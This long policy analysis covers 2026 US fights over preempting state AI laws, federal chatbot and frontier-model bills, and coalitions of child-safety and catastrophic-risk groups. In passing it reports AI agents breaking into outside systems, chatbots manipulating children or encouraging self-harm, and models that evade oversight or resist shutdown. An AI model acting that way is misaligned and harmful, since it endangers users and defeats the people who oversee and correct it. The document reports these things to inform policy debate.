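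In June 2026, the administration made its most tempting offer to child-protection groups. It would support the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA) if Congress blocked some state AI laws. Bereaved parents had campaigned for KOSA for years. The Senate version includes a duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to reduce harm from design features such as endless scrolling and algorithmic recommendations.

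Senator Marsha Blackburn, whose retreat helped defeat the 2025 ban, negotiated the package with the White House. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes its terms as three years of preemption in exchange for KOSA, age verification and the NO FAKES Act, which protects people's voices and likenesses. *Republicans Face Last Chance Before Midterms to Protect Kids From Online Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) also lists the App Store Accountability Act. Blackburn's office promised that the package would stop short of overriding every state law on AI or children's safety.

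Blackburn had her own reasons to want a deal. She was running for governor of Tennessee and Trump had not endorsed a candidate, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *The plan to trade kids' safety rules for AI preemption*. The administration invited two groups of visitors that week. The first included the American Principles Project, the Ethics and Public Policy Center, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and a national organisation against sexual violence. The second came from industry and reportedly included Apple, Meta, Google and xAI.

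Common Sense Media, Fairplay and ParentsTogether were not among the advocacy groups named. The White House had mostly chosen conservative organisations, which might have been easier to separate from a coalition that also included unions and Democrats. One unnamed conservative leader told Mitchell that the package was the administration's "last shot" at winning over part of the populist revolt against AI, but the leader had reservations about the preemption it might contain.

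The digital-rights group Fight for the Future said that Meta dropped its opposition to KOSA after reports of the package, in a statement quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*. The group opposes KOSA and cited Meta's reversal as a sign that the bill was not really about accountability. A simpler explanation is that Meta had lobbied for both preemption and the app-store bill, and was willing to accept KOSA to get them.

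Child-protection groups faced a similar trade-off. KOSA's duty of care would be a large gain, but its supporters designed it mainly for social media. If the preemption clause covered chatbot laws, children could become safer on Instagram but less safe on Character.AI. The effect depended largely on wording that the negotiators had not settled. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) reported that White House officials disagreed about how far preemption should go, and that children's advocacy groups were "uncomfortable" with overriding state laws.

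The article does not name the groups. The clearest statement of their common position is an undated letter signed by Common Sense Media, Encode, Fairplay, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation and others. The signatories welcomed federal action to protect families but said it "must not come at the expense of states' constitutional authority". The National Center on Sexual Exploitation was also at the June meetings, but that does not mean it accepted the terms.

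This appeal to state authority protected both chatbot laws and frontier-model laws, so a refusal on these grounds is weak evidence of whether the children's groups cared about frontier rules.

The House then offered them much of what they wanted without the trade. On 29 June it passed the KIDS Act, which combined parts of 14 proposals. Politico's *Kids safety package wins House approval* reports that the bill set minimum federal standards, let states adopt stronger ones and left out AI preemption. But it left out KOSA's duty of care too. Fairplay (2026) called the vote "a valuable step forward" and asked for KOSA to be passed with the duty of care that year. It credited the bereaved parents of ParentsSOS, a network it works with, for strengthening the House text. Fairplay's *KIDS Act Statement* (2026) said that nobody had worked harder for the duty of care than these parents.

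KOSA's sponsors, Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026), were harsher. *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* called the House bill "a pale imitation of Big Tech accountability". The two senators agreed on the duty of care but not on what to concede for it. Blackburn was still working on the White House deal, while Richard Blumenthal, KOSA's Democratic sponsor, told Axios in *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026) that preemption "should not be a part of it, period".

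On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously approved KOSA (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*), one of four bills on addictive design and chatbots that it advanced that day (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The two chambers still had to agree on a text. But the House had shown that a children's bill could pass without AI preemption, which made the White House's support less valuable. The child-protection groups now had a practical reason to hold out, in addition to any loyalty to their partners.

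### Frontier rules in exchange for state laws

On 4 June, a few days before the White House meetings, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R-California) and Lori Trahan (D-Massachusetts) released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The draft contained an offer to the other side of the alliance.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes what catastrophic-risk groups would have gained from the draft. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish safety frameworks explaining how they judge whether a model could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, how they guard the model's files against theft, and how they respond to models that evade oversight during internal use. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes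 State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft also required audits twice a year.

In return, states could not enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Trahan's office said that the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. California would also lose a law that makes developers summarise their training data, and part of another on marking AI-generated content. Artists and present-harm groups care about these rules more than catastrophic-risk groups do.

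State laws on the use or deployment of AI would survive. A rule requiring chatbots to refer suicidal children to a crisis line looks safe under that test. A rule against flattery or simulated affection is less secure, because companies produce and remove those traits largely through training, and a developer could argue that the rule regulates how it builds the model. Opponents claimed that the preemption would reach further than its sponsors said.

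Americans for Responsible Innovation rejected the draft. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the present minimum for state AI laws into a federal maximum. He praised state lawmakers for "fighting for families and communities". The group had begun advertising in Massachusetts earlier that week to press Trahan to oppose any ban on state AI laws.

Brendan Steinhauser, chief executive of the Alliance for Secure AI, another group focused on advanced AI, praised the draft for addressing catastrophic risk and loss of control. He still opposed it, partly because he thought existing state laws protected children and consumers much better than the draft would. Labour unions and consumer advocates also objected, and House Democrats rejected the draft within hours of its release.

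This is better evidence of commitment than anything in the 2025 campaign, because two groups worried about advanced AI turned down federal rules that were in some respects stricter than existing state laws. The California and New York laws do not require audits twice a year, and New York caps the total fine for a first violation at $1 million. Steinhauser gave his partners' concerns as one of his reasons for refusing.

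The sacrifice was limited, though. The draft would have stopped states from strengthening frontier rules for three years while the technology was changing fast, so the groups also had their own cause to protect. Its sponsors had published it as a discussion draft to hear objections, and it was not about to become law. Rejecting it improved the chance of a better offer.

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and others introduced a revised offer, the FRONTIER Act, which concentrated on transparency, independent audits and incident reports for the largest developers. In a summary quoted in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the sponsors presented uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills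 by mid-September, but none had reached the floor.

The Senate's negotiators were considering a stronger federal role. Their September draft would have required developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. It would also have let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, though companies could challenge the decision in federal court. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays these terms from a Reuters report based on four unnamed sources. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

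The negotiators were Republican majority leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. They had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the safety tests. A group that mainly fears the release of an uncontrollable model would value a government power to block that release more than a state law that requires a safety plan. But the negotiators had published no text, so advocacy groups had few specific terms to accept or reject.

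The duty of care in this draft concerned catastrophic risks such as biological and nuclear threats, unlike the one in KOSA. A chatbot that harmed one teenager would not obviously have breached it. Families could therefore have lost state protections and gained nothing from the federal law, even though it used "duty of care", the term they favoured.

None of the organisations covered here appears to have accepted preemption in exchange for the child protections in these offers. It is unclear where the Center for Humane Technology, the Secure AI Project, ParentsTogether, Tech Oversight, the Tech Justice Law Project, EPIC and AI Now stand on the 2026 offers. All of them except the Secure AI Project had signed at least one letter against the 2025 ban, so a sudden change of mind is unlikely.

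Among the groups that did speak, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation invoked families when they refused the trade. Common Sense Media defended AI safety laws in general terms but did not, in turn, mention bioweapons or loss of control in its statements. Appeals to families are more popular, so both sides may simply have chosen the argument most likely to work.

### The federal chatbot bills

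Congress was also considering bills that dealt with chatbots directly. Three of them came to represent different views on what a child should be allowed to use.

Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced the CHAT Act in September 2025. It would require age verification for companion chatbots and a parent's consent before a child could use one. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal announced the stricter GUARD Act alongside bereaved parents that October. It would ban companion chatbots for minors and make companies verify users' ages.

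Cruz's CHATBOT Act of 2026 leaves more to parents. Cruz wrote it with the Democrats Brian Schatz and Adam Schiff and the Utah Republican John Curtis. A child would need a parent's consent to open an account, which would start with protective settings, including limits on time and on the chatbot's memory. The bill would ban targeted advertising to minors and pay for research into how chatbots affect them. The Federal Trade Commission and state attorneys general would enforce it.

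Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation endorsed Cruz's bill. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Statements of Support for CHATBOT Act*, Encode's co-executive director, Sunny Gandhi, called the bill "a smart, bipartisan step forward", and Carson said that chatbots for children should put their well-being first. Other supporters included the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the American Principles Project, Concerned Women for America and the public-policy arm of the Southern Baptist Convention.

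Common Sense Media, Fairplay and ParentsTogether are not on the list. This doesn't prove that they opposed the bill, because Cruz's committee compiled the statements to promote it and wasn't very careful. One statement, by Neil Chilson, a supporter of the 2025 ban, praises a different bill. Still, it is odd that a list of endorsements for a children's bill includes two groups from the catastrophic-risk camp but not the best-known child-protection groups.

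Cruz had led the attempt to ban state AI laws, and Encode had helped defeat it. By backing his chatbot bill, Encode showed that it could judge a proposal separately from its sponsor. Encode may also have benefited from a friendly relationship with the senator whose committee would handle any frontier-model law. Both explanations fit the facts, and Encode gave up little by endorsing the bill.

Curtis and Schiff proposed the SAFE KIDS Act on 23 June, partly in response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support (Ripon Advance's *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis* (2026)). In late July, Husted and the New Jersey Democrat Andy Kim introduced a bill that would bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or having romantic interactions with children (News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026)).

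### Privacy and free speech

The main objection to these bills is that a company cannot treat children differently until it knows which users are children. R Street Institute's *Coalition outlines concerns over the Children Harmed by AI Technology (CHAT) Act* (2025) argues that age verification usually means scanning an identity document or a face, and that companies then store the results where hackers can steal them. Parental consent makes this worse, because a parent must prove their identity and their relationship to the child. The coalition cites a breach at a verification firm that exposed more than a million records. It also notes that one provider of virtual private networks, which can disguise a user's location, reported a 1,400% rise in sign-ups when Britain began requiring age checks.

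These are serious drawbacks, and they affect adults too. Some methods are less intrusive, such as the age signals from phones and app stores that Adam's Law relies on first. A law can also let a company give every user the protections designed for a child.

The coalition's complaint about the CHAT Act's scope is weaker. The coalition calls the definition of a companion chatbot "hopelessly broad" and says it would cover ChatGPT, Siri and customer-service tools. But the definition it quotes covers only systems whose "primary purpose" is to simulate friendship, emotional interaction or something similar, which describes Replika much better than a customer-service tool. The definition may actually be too narrow, because OpenAI could argue that companionship is not the primary purpose of ChatGPT, the product Adam Raine used.

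The Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the parental model itself. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) accepts that Congress should examine young people's use of AI but opposes imposing one approach on every household. In an article on the KIDS Act, republished by Techdirt, Mullin notes that the KOSA section includes a disclaimer that it does not require age verification. He expects the disclaimer to have little effect because the package sets different age rules for different services, and companies facing that legal risk may find it safest to check every user's age.

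Some supporters of preemption also disliked the trade. *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption* (Loesel, 2026), written for the free-market James Madison Institute, describes the June package as giving up free expression online to obtain free markets. The White House was therefore losing support from children's advocates, who disliked the preemption, and from part of the movement for preemption, which disliked the children's bills.

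### The position in early December 2026

Events that autumn made it harder to win support for a deal on preemption. In September, companies disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems, and an Anthropic researcher's resignation over the risk of extinction drew wide attention. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to speed two AI safety bills through the Senate, and that the White House instead signed a voluntary accord with leading companies.

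Catastrophic-risk advocates did not accept every federal bill. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that AI safety advocates widely criticised the draft, and argues that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release.

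Democrats then won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lawmakers who opposed preemption could expect a better bargaining position if they waited.

By 4 December there were three leading proposals on frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a model's release. Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act was the least prescriptive and no longer had Obernolte's formal support. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI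 companies, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". Six months earlier, Trahan herself had proposed a three-year freeze. The alliance's steady opposition probably contributed to the change, but so did the elections, the September incidents, and the governors and state lawmakers who had resisted preemption from the start.

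Americans for Responsible Innovation kept pressing for child protection while Congress had frontier bills before it that asked for no concession from the states. A group that had taken up the issue only to advance those bills could have dropped it. Its article *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), published on 30 November, called on Congress to create a duty of care for chatbot companies and make them test their products for risks to minors and publish the results. It cited Common Sense Media's October rating of ChatGPT for Teens as an "unacceptable risk". An article is a much smaller commitment than a lobbying campaign, but this one was about children throughout. No federal law yet required a company to test a chatbot for child safety, and Congress had passed none of the three frontier proposals.

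## Joint declarations and family coalitions in 2026

Until the end of 2025, groups focused on catastrophic risk, present harms and child protection mostly worked together on one bill, or against one threat, at a time. In 2026 some of them tried to agree on what they wanted from AI policy in general. The broadest attempt, the Pro-Human AI Declaration in March, combined protection for children with a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Bereaved parents, unions and churches signed it, but Common Sense Media, Fairplay and ParentsTogether did not. Two coalitions that campaigned mainly for children did not ask for a prohibition on superintelligence.

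### The meeting in New Orleans

The Future of Life Institute organised the declaration. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026) describes a private conference of about 90 political, religious and community leaders at a New Orleans hotel, where guests learned who else was coming only when they arrived. Those who spoke to Nguyen said their invitations came from Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who co-founded the institute. One had also attended a trial meeting in Manhattan. Nguyen places the conference in early January, but the institute's copy of the text, *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), dates it to 26–28 January.

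The institute deliberately left out AI companies, although Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis had supported its 2017 Asilomar principles for AI research. Emilia Javorsky of the institute told Nguyen that the organisers invited only civil society this time because companies are so large and rich that their views tend to dominate any meeting they attend.

According to the institute's press release, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the participants wrote the text over several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, helped draft it but missed the conference. She said her union and the institute had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it".

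Even the least popular principle won the approval of 94% of those attending, but the institute had chosen the guests, so the figure is less remarkable than it sounds. Signatories to the institute's copy need only agree with "the spirit" of the principles. In the preamble, which is in its name alone, the institute warns of a "race to replace" human beings.

### What the signatories agreed to

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) contains 33 principles. Seven concern human control of AI, and another seven concern family, childhood and relationships. The rest cover monopolies, personal liberty and companies' legal responsibility.

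The child-protection clause would bar companies from exploiting children through "emotional attachment or leverage". Another clause would require developers to test chatbots before release, as drug makers test medicines, for effects such as increased suicidal thoughts and worsening mental illness. A third would prohibit designs that cause compulsive use through flattery or attachment. These demands resemble the allegations in the Garcia and Raine lawsuits and go further than most chatbot laws that states had passed by then.

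The superintelligence clause would prohibit development until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Related clauses would require an off-switch for powerful systems and forbid designs that can copy themselves, improve themselves without human involvement or resist being shut down. Another clause covers both camps' concerns by calling for criminal penalties for executives responsible for prohibited products aimed at children or for systems that cause catastrophic harm.

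The declaration openly stated the catastrophic-risk camp's main demand, which the children's letters of 2025 had avoided. A parent who read it before signing would have known what the organisers wanted.

But the text omits several questions that had already divided the partners. It does not mention age assurance, which privacy advocates oppose and many family groups want. It also leaves open whether Congress may override state laws, and who would run the tests and decide whether a product had passed. The signatories had a list of shared aims but would still have to negotiate any bill from the beginning. Project Liberty Institute, a signatory, noted that the provisions on liability and competition needed more work before they could become policy.

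The institute also polled 1,004 likely voters. According to the declaration's website, 73% wanted children protected from manipulative AI, and 69% wanted superintelligence prohibited until it is proven safe. The small gap suggests that the two demands can appear together without the second putting people off. Voters may still care more about one than the other, since people can agree with a statement without caring much about it, and existential risk ranked last among people's concerns in the 2025 Seismic poll.

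### Who signed and who stayed out

By December 2026 the list had 908 people and 313 organisations. The count of organisations overstates the declaration's institutional support, because some are listed twice and others are very small businesses, including a travel adviser's.

The important signatories are still unusually varied. They include the teachers' union, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the Progressive Democrats of America. Steve Bannon signed, as did Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. ControlAI and PauseAI, which campaign against the development of superintelligence, signed alongside Public Citizen and Common Cause. The institute at first said that the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, had signed, but the signatory was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body.

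Several bereaved parents signed for their own organisations: Megan Garcia for the Blessed Mother Family Foundation, Julianna Arnold for Parents RISE! and Maurine Molak for David's Legacy Foundation. Joann Bogard of ParentsSOS, the network that works with Fairplay, also signed.

Five of the twelve organisations that recur in the chatbot campaigns signed: the Future of Life Institute, Encode, the Center for Humane Technology, Tech Oversight and Tech Justice Law. Encode and the Center for Humane Technology had received grants from the institute. Tech Oversight and Tech Justice Law had not, as far as their published funding shows, and they came from the present-harm side, so the institute's reach extended beyond the groups it funded.

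Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Secure AI Project, Common Sense Media, Fairplay, ParentsTogether, EPIC and AI Now did not sign. None appears to have explained why, and not signing does not prove that they disagree. Justin Bullock of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded AI Now and now runs the Signal Foundation, signed as individuals.

The declaration's text suggests possible reasons for these groups' absence. A prohibition on superintelligence goes far beyond the bills that most of them were promoting, and a lobbyist who has to win over moderate legislators might not want to defend it. Common Sense Media had a further difficulty, because one principle is that AI companies must not have undue influence over the rules that govern them, and the group's joint ballot measure with OpenAI was still only on hold. That would not explain Fairplay's absence.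 The declaration had the support of individual parents but not of the three child-protection groups with the most experience of passing laws.

### Children first, bioweapons later

In remarks to a Canadian parliamentary committee, transcribed by openparliament.ca, Tegmark recommended starting with child safety because it is "so incredibly politically salient and winnable right now". He said that once governments required companies to show that a chatbot did not greatly increase the risk of suicide among children, they could add tests for whether a product helps terrorists make bioweapons or could overthrow the government.

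He described the same sequence to a journalist that March, predicting that after the first tests for children's products "people will come along" and propose further requirements (*A roadmap for AI, if anyone will listen*, 2026, poweredbyai.app's copy of a TechCrunch article).

This is close to issue-borrowing, since Tegmark explains the choice of children's safety by its political usefulness. It is also stronger evidence than John Sherman's remark about "side roads", because Tegmark helped found the organisation that convened the coalition and paid for much of the campaign around it. But his plan does not depend on deceiving parents. He set it out in public, and the parents who signed the declaration endorsed both parts of it. They might reasonably think a testing requirement for chatbots is worth having even if their allies want it mainly as a precedent.

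The institute's work for children is a better guide than its motives. In February 2026 it began an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million. Hardin lists Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina as the first states. In March Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, directed state agencies to work with the institute on a training course for crisis counsellors and a form for reporting harm from companion apps. Training counsellors has no obvious role in preventing superintelligence. The project brought the institute closer to a powerful governor, but it also gave the families' cause more practical help than signing a letter would have.

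### Two coalitions for children

In November 2025, four months before the declaration, a group of children's, family and consumer organisations recommended much stricter rules for companion chatbots. Axios' *Youth and family groups push chatbot restrictions* names Common Sense Media, Fairplay, Public Citizen, the Consumer Federation of America and the Young People's Alliance. The conservative groups were American Compass, which works on economic policy, and the Family Policy Alliance. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's organisation, The Anxious Generation, also took part.

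They wanted lawmakers to let only adults use chatbots that form relationships or behave like people. A product would qualify if its behaviour could lead someone to believe it had "humanity, sentience, emotions or desires". Companies would have to use reasonable age verification, and families would be able to sue. A therapeutic chatbot might be exempt if regulators treated it as a medical device or a doctor supervised its use.

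These recommendations resemble Senator Hawley's GUARD Act. They are more specific than anything on children in the declaration, and a legislator could turn them into a bill fairly quickly. They also deal directly with age verification, which the declaration avoids.

The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, launched on 23 March 2026, three days after the White House published its framework for overriding state AI laws. It planned to spend at least $10 million that year. Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026) reports that the money would go on lobbying and on advertisements featuring parents, creators and workers. Its chief executive, Janet Kelly, said the group would oppose technology companies that wanted "regulatory and legal amnesty" and an end to state protections.

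The Alliance's policy council includes the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, the Institute for Family Studies, the Family Policy Alliance and the American Principles Project. Its chairman, Brad Littlejohn, is from American Compass. The Alliance also named the Heritage Foundation as a member, and several news outlets repeated this. *Big Tech in the Crosshairs of New Coalition With Lots to Spend* (Mitchell, 2026) carries a correction that Heritage is not a member.

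| | November 2025 recommendations | Pro-Human AI Declaration | Alliance for a Better Future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Children's, family and consumer groups of left and right | Catastrophic-risk groups, unions, churches, parents and some present-harm groups | Mostly conservative family groups |
| Main demand for children | Humanlike chatbots for adults only | Testing before release; no exploitation of emotional attachment | Strong child-safety laws, federal and state |
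| Superintelligence | No reported demand | Prohibition until proven safe | No reported demand |
| Recurring organisations that took part | Common Sense Media, Fairplay | Future of Life Institute, Encode, Center for Humane Technology, Tech Oversight, Tech Justice Law | None |
| Known money | None reported | Future of Life Institute convened it and funded related advertising | At least $10 million planned; donors not named |

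There is little sign that catastrophic-risk groups were behind the November recommendations. None is among the members Axios names. The closest link is the Young People's Alliance, which had joined Encode's complaint about Replika and later signed the declaration, but it has campaigned on young people's loneliness in its own right.

The Alliance for a Better Future is harder to judge because the launch reports gave the size of its budget without naming a donor. One member, the Institute for Family Studies, has a $550,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, and its Michael Toscano endorsed the declaration in the institute's press release. But that grant would cover only about a twentieth of the Alliance's minimum budget, even if the family institute passed on all of it. One member therefore works with a catastrophic-risk funder, but the grant doesn't establish who funds the Alliance as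 a whole. The Alliance, which criticises technology companies for buying influence, could easily settle the question by naming its donors.

The Alliance and the declaration's signatories also disagree about where AI should be heading. The Alliance's launch video raises the question of whether people will control AI or AI will control them, a concern it shares with the Future of Life Institute. But its chairman, Tim Estes, wants trustworthy products so that America can "win the AI race" (Alliance for Better Future, *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*). Kelly likewise told Macias (2026), in *New AI coalition targets Washington, Big Tech*, that America could "make great AI with American values". The signatories want to halt the most ambitious part of that race. The two groups could therefore support the same chatbot bill and still oppose each other over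 a limit on frontier training.

### Humans First and the astroturf charge

Humans First tried to recruit members from the same mixture of people. It began as a project of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that works on catastrophic risk, and by early 2026 it was holding public meetings in churches and halls. Its organisers included Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme, and Alexander McCoy, who had organised events for Kamala Harris. They asked politicians to refuse money from large AI companies and supported a Florida bill that would require children to get a parent's permission for a companion chatbot account.

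The charge of astroturfing came from The Dossier, the newsletter that had accused the Utah campaign of smuggling in AI regulation. In *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, Jordan Schachtel writes that two employees of the Center for AI Safety incorporated Humans First without publicizing where they worked, and that staff of groups linked to effective altruism filled its early Instagram account. He adds that the centre had received more than $12 million from the foundation that Dustin Moskovitz funds. In his account, Allen and the other conservatives were there to make a left-wing plan for censorship acceptable to Republicans.

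David Sacks shared the article while Humans First was holding a meeting in Manhattan, and Elon Musk called it "troubling". In NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, Allen responded that he had "not been head-hunted and stooged" and had worked on the subject for years. The Center for AI Safety, also responding, said that the less influence effective altruism had on AI safety, the better. Jeremy Ornstein, another organiser, confirmed that the centre had incubated Humans First and lent it money, which Humans First would repay from individual donations.

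Schachtel was right about the group's origins, and they mattered because Humans First presented itself as a movement of everyday people. Its organisers acknowledged the centre's role when reporters asked, but someone who found the group on Instagram would not have heard that answer. Schachtel's claim about censorship is much weaker. He offers little evidence that Humans First wanted to control political content, and he accepts that Bannon's and Glenn Beck's worries about AI may be genuine.

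The cross-party version of Humans First lasted about a month after the Manhattan meeting. The group then relaunched as "grassroots conservatives" led by Amy Kremer, who had helped organise the rally near the White House on 6 January 2021. Kremer told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026) that the original idea was good in theory, but that left and right "operate in completely different ways", down to their vocabulary. She denied taking money from Moskovitz and said the group had separated from the Center for AI Safety before she joined.

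In May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed the new group's letter asking the president to have the most powerful models examined and approved before release. Kremer said she became involved because of reports that chatbots had manipulated children and that AI had helped adults harm themselves or commit crimes. She moved from those concerns to supporting approval of frontier models, as Tegmark expects the public to do. Her case is weak evidence for his theory, though, because she did so inside an organisation that a catastrophic-risk group had created.

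### The objection from the left

Spitfire News, an independent news site whose reporter attended the Manhattan meeting, raised a different concern, that Republicans hostile to LGBTQ people would often be the ones enforcing the laws. The site says Senator Blackburn had strongly implied that she wanted the Kids Online Safety Act to stop children from becoming transgender by limiting what they could read online. A Humans First organiser had praised Blackburn's plan for national AI rules, and in Florida the group supported DeSantis's bill.

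The reporter also noted that the organisers supported a bill that would probably make adults prove their age with identity documents, even though almost everyone in the room raised a hand when asked about fear of mass surveillance. Allen dismissed the backlash against age verification. McCoy said he had made "weird bedfellows" in the fight against large AI companies, including people he disagreed with on almost everything else.

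In reply, McCoy explains why someone would join such an alliance but does not address what happens after a bill passes. The objection has more force against some measures than others. An unfriendly official would have little room to target LGBTQ teenagers under a rule against encouraging self-harm, but more under a broad duty to protect children from harm, because the official may have a say in what counts as harmful. Requiring parental consent is a problem even with a fair-minded enforcer, since a gay teenager with hostile parents may be using a chatbot because they cannot talk at home.

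The Future of Life Institute faces the same objection over its work with DeSantis, although a course for counsellors gives the state far less power than a new law would. The declaration protects freedom of speech and association in general terms but does not specifically address LGBTQ young people. That omission probably made it easier for evangelical leaders and progressive groups to sign the same text.

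### Signs of persistence in autumn 2026

The midterm elections gave the partners another reason to work together, though often within one party. In early October, Guardrails Action, an AI safety group, and several progressive organisations sent candidates a list of demands. *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* (Gold, 2026) quotes their warning that politicians who did not commit to safety regulation would face "active, mobilized opposition". Kremer was organising Trump supporters while Guardrails Action worked with progressives, so the movement kept allies on both sides, but they no longer had to work together directly.

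Two weeks later a youth-led AI safety group published its own platform. *Youth-led AI safety group demands protections for young users* (Gold, 2026) lists the group's top goals as preventing catastrophic risk, letting states pass their own laws, protecting people against digital fakes and encouraging design that helps and protects users. One organisation thus combined the concerns of both camps, with catastrophic risk first. Young people campaigning for young users are also harder to accuse of adopting an issue that isn't their own.

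Common Sense Media kept its focus on children rather than superintelligence. At the end of October it held a summit on AI and the next generation, with Chelsea Clinton and the former surgeon general Vivek Murthy among the speakers. The headline of Luscombe (2026), *'Social Media on Steroids.' Advocates for Children Call for Guardrails Around AI*, compares AI to social media, which these advocates had fought for a decade.

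Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk earlier that month and, at the same time, urged OpenAI to keep teenagers off ChatGPT altogether (Fried, 2026, *Not safe for kids*). OpenAI had endorsed Adam's Law only six weeks before. Common Sense Media was evidently still willing to criticise its former campaign partner, which gave the groups that had distrusted the January deal some reason to think better of it.

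## Whether protecting children also reduces wider AI risks

Supporters of the alliance argue that the same rules can protect children and reduce the risk of catastrophe. If so, parents and catastrophic-risk groups have a reason to work together that does not depend on goodwill. Laws that require companies to look for dangers and disclose them can serve both aims, but age checks and bans on companion chatbots do almost nothing about catastrophic risk. Even under laws that serve both aims, companies need different tests for each kind of danger.

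### Eight measures compared

A month after Governor Newsom vetoed AB 1064, Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* argued that popular child safety measures could lay the groundwork for wider AI rules. The table applies that argument to eight measures that legislators have passed or considered. Nobody has measured these effects, so the last column is a judgement based on how each measure works.

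| Measure | How it could protect a child | How it could prevent a catastrophe | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Testers find that a chatbot encourages self-harm or dependence, and the company fixes it or delays the launch | Testers find that a model can help build a weapon or evade control, and the company fixes it or delays the launch | Large, but the tests differ |
| Independent audits | An outsider checks that the company follows its child-safety policy | An outsider checks that the company follows its plan for dangerous capabilities | Large if one audit covers both |
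| Incident reports | Regulators notice a pattern after the first few cases | Regulators learn of near misses before a disaster | Large if the law counts both kinds of incident |
| Whistleblower protection | Staff can reveal that managers ignored warnings about young users | Staff can reveal a dangerous model, even before release | Large |
| Duty of care | Companies must deal with foreseeable hazards in the design | Companies must take precautions against foreseeable mass harm | Partial; depends on whom the duty protects |
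| Liability | Families can sue, so unsafe design costs money | The threat of lawsuits may deter recklessness | Partial; weakest for the largest harms |
| Age assurance | The company learns which users need protection | No direct effect | Very small |
| Bans on companions for minors | Children lose access to a product that could harm them | No direct effect | Very small |

Danny Weiss, the chief advocacy officer of Common Sense Media, compares a chatbot to a child's car seat, which must be tested before children use it. Weiss preferred the first version of AB 1064, which included audits, and expects that looking for a product's harms would benefit other people as well as children. Transformer extends the argument to chemical and biological weapons and to loss of control. This is plausible because, in each case, a testing law makes a company look for a danger before release and can give someone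 the power to hold back a product that fails.

The tests have little in common. Testers have to imitate weeks of conversation with a lonely teenager to examine a companion chatbot, whereas for a frontier model they try to extract weapons instructions or see whether it resists being shut down. A laboratory that does one of these well may have nobody qualified to do the other. A chatbot also can't harm children until they can use it, but a frontier model could cause serious damage while its developer is still using it internally, so a test that the law requires only at launch would come too late.

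Audits have a similar limit. When a company hires an auditor under Adam's Law to check its crisis protocol, the auditor has no reason to ask about weapons. But a later law on frontier models could reuse the rules on auditors' independence and access to records, and regulators would already have experience reading audit results.

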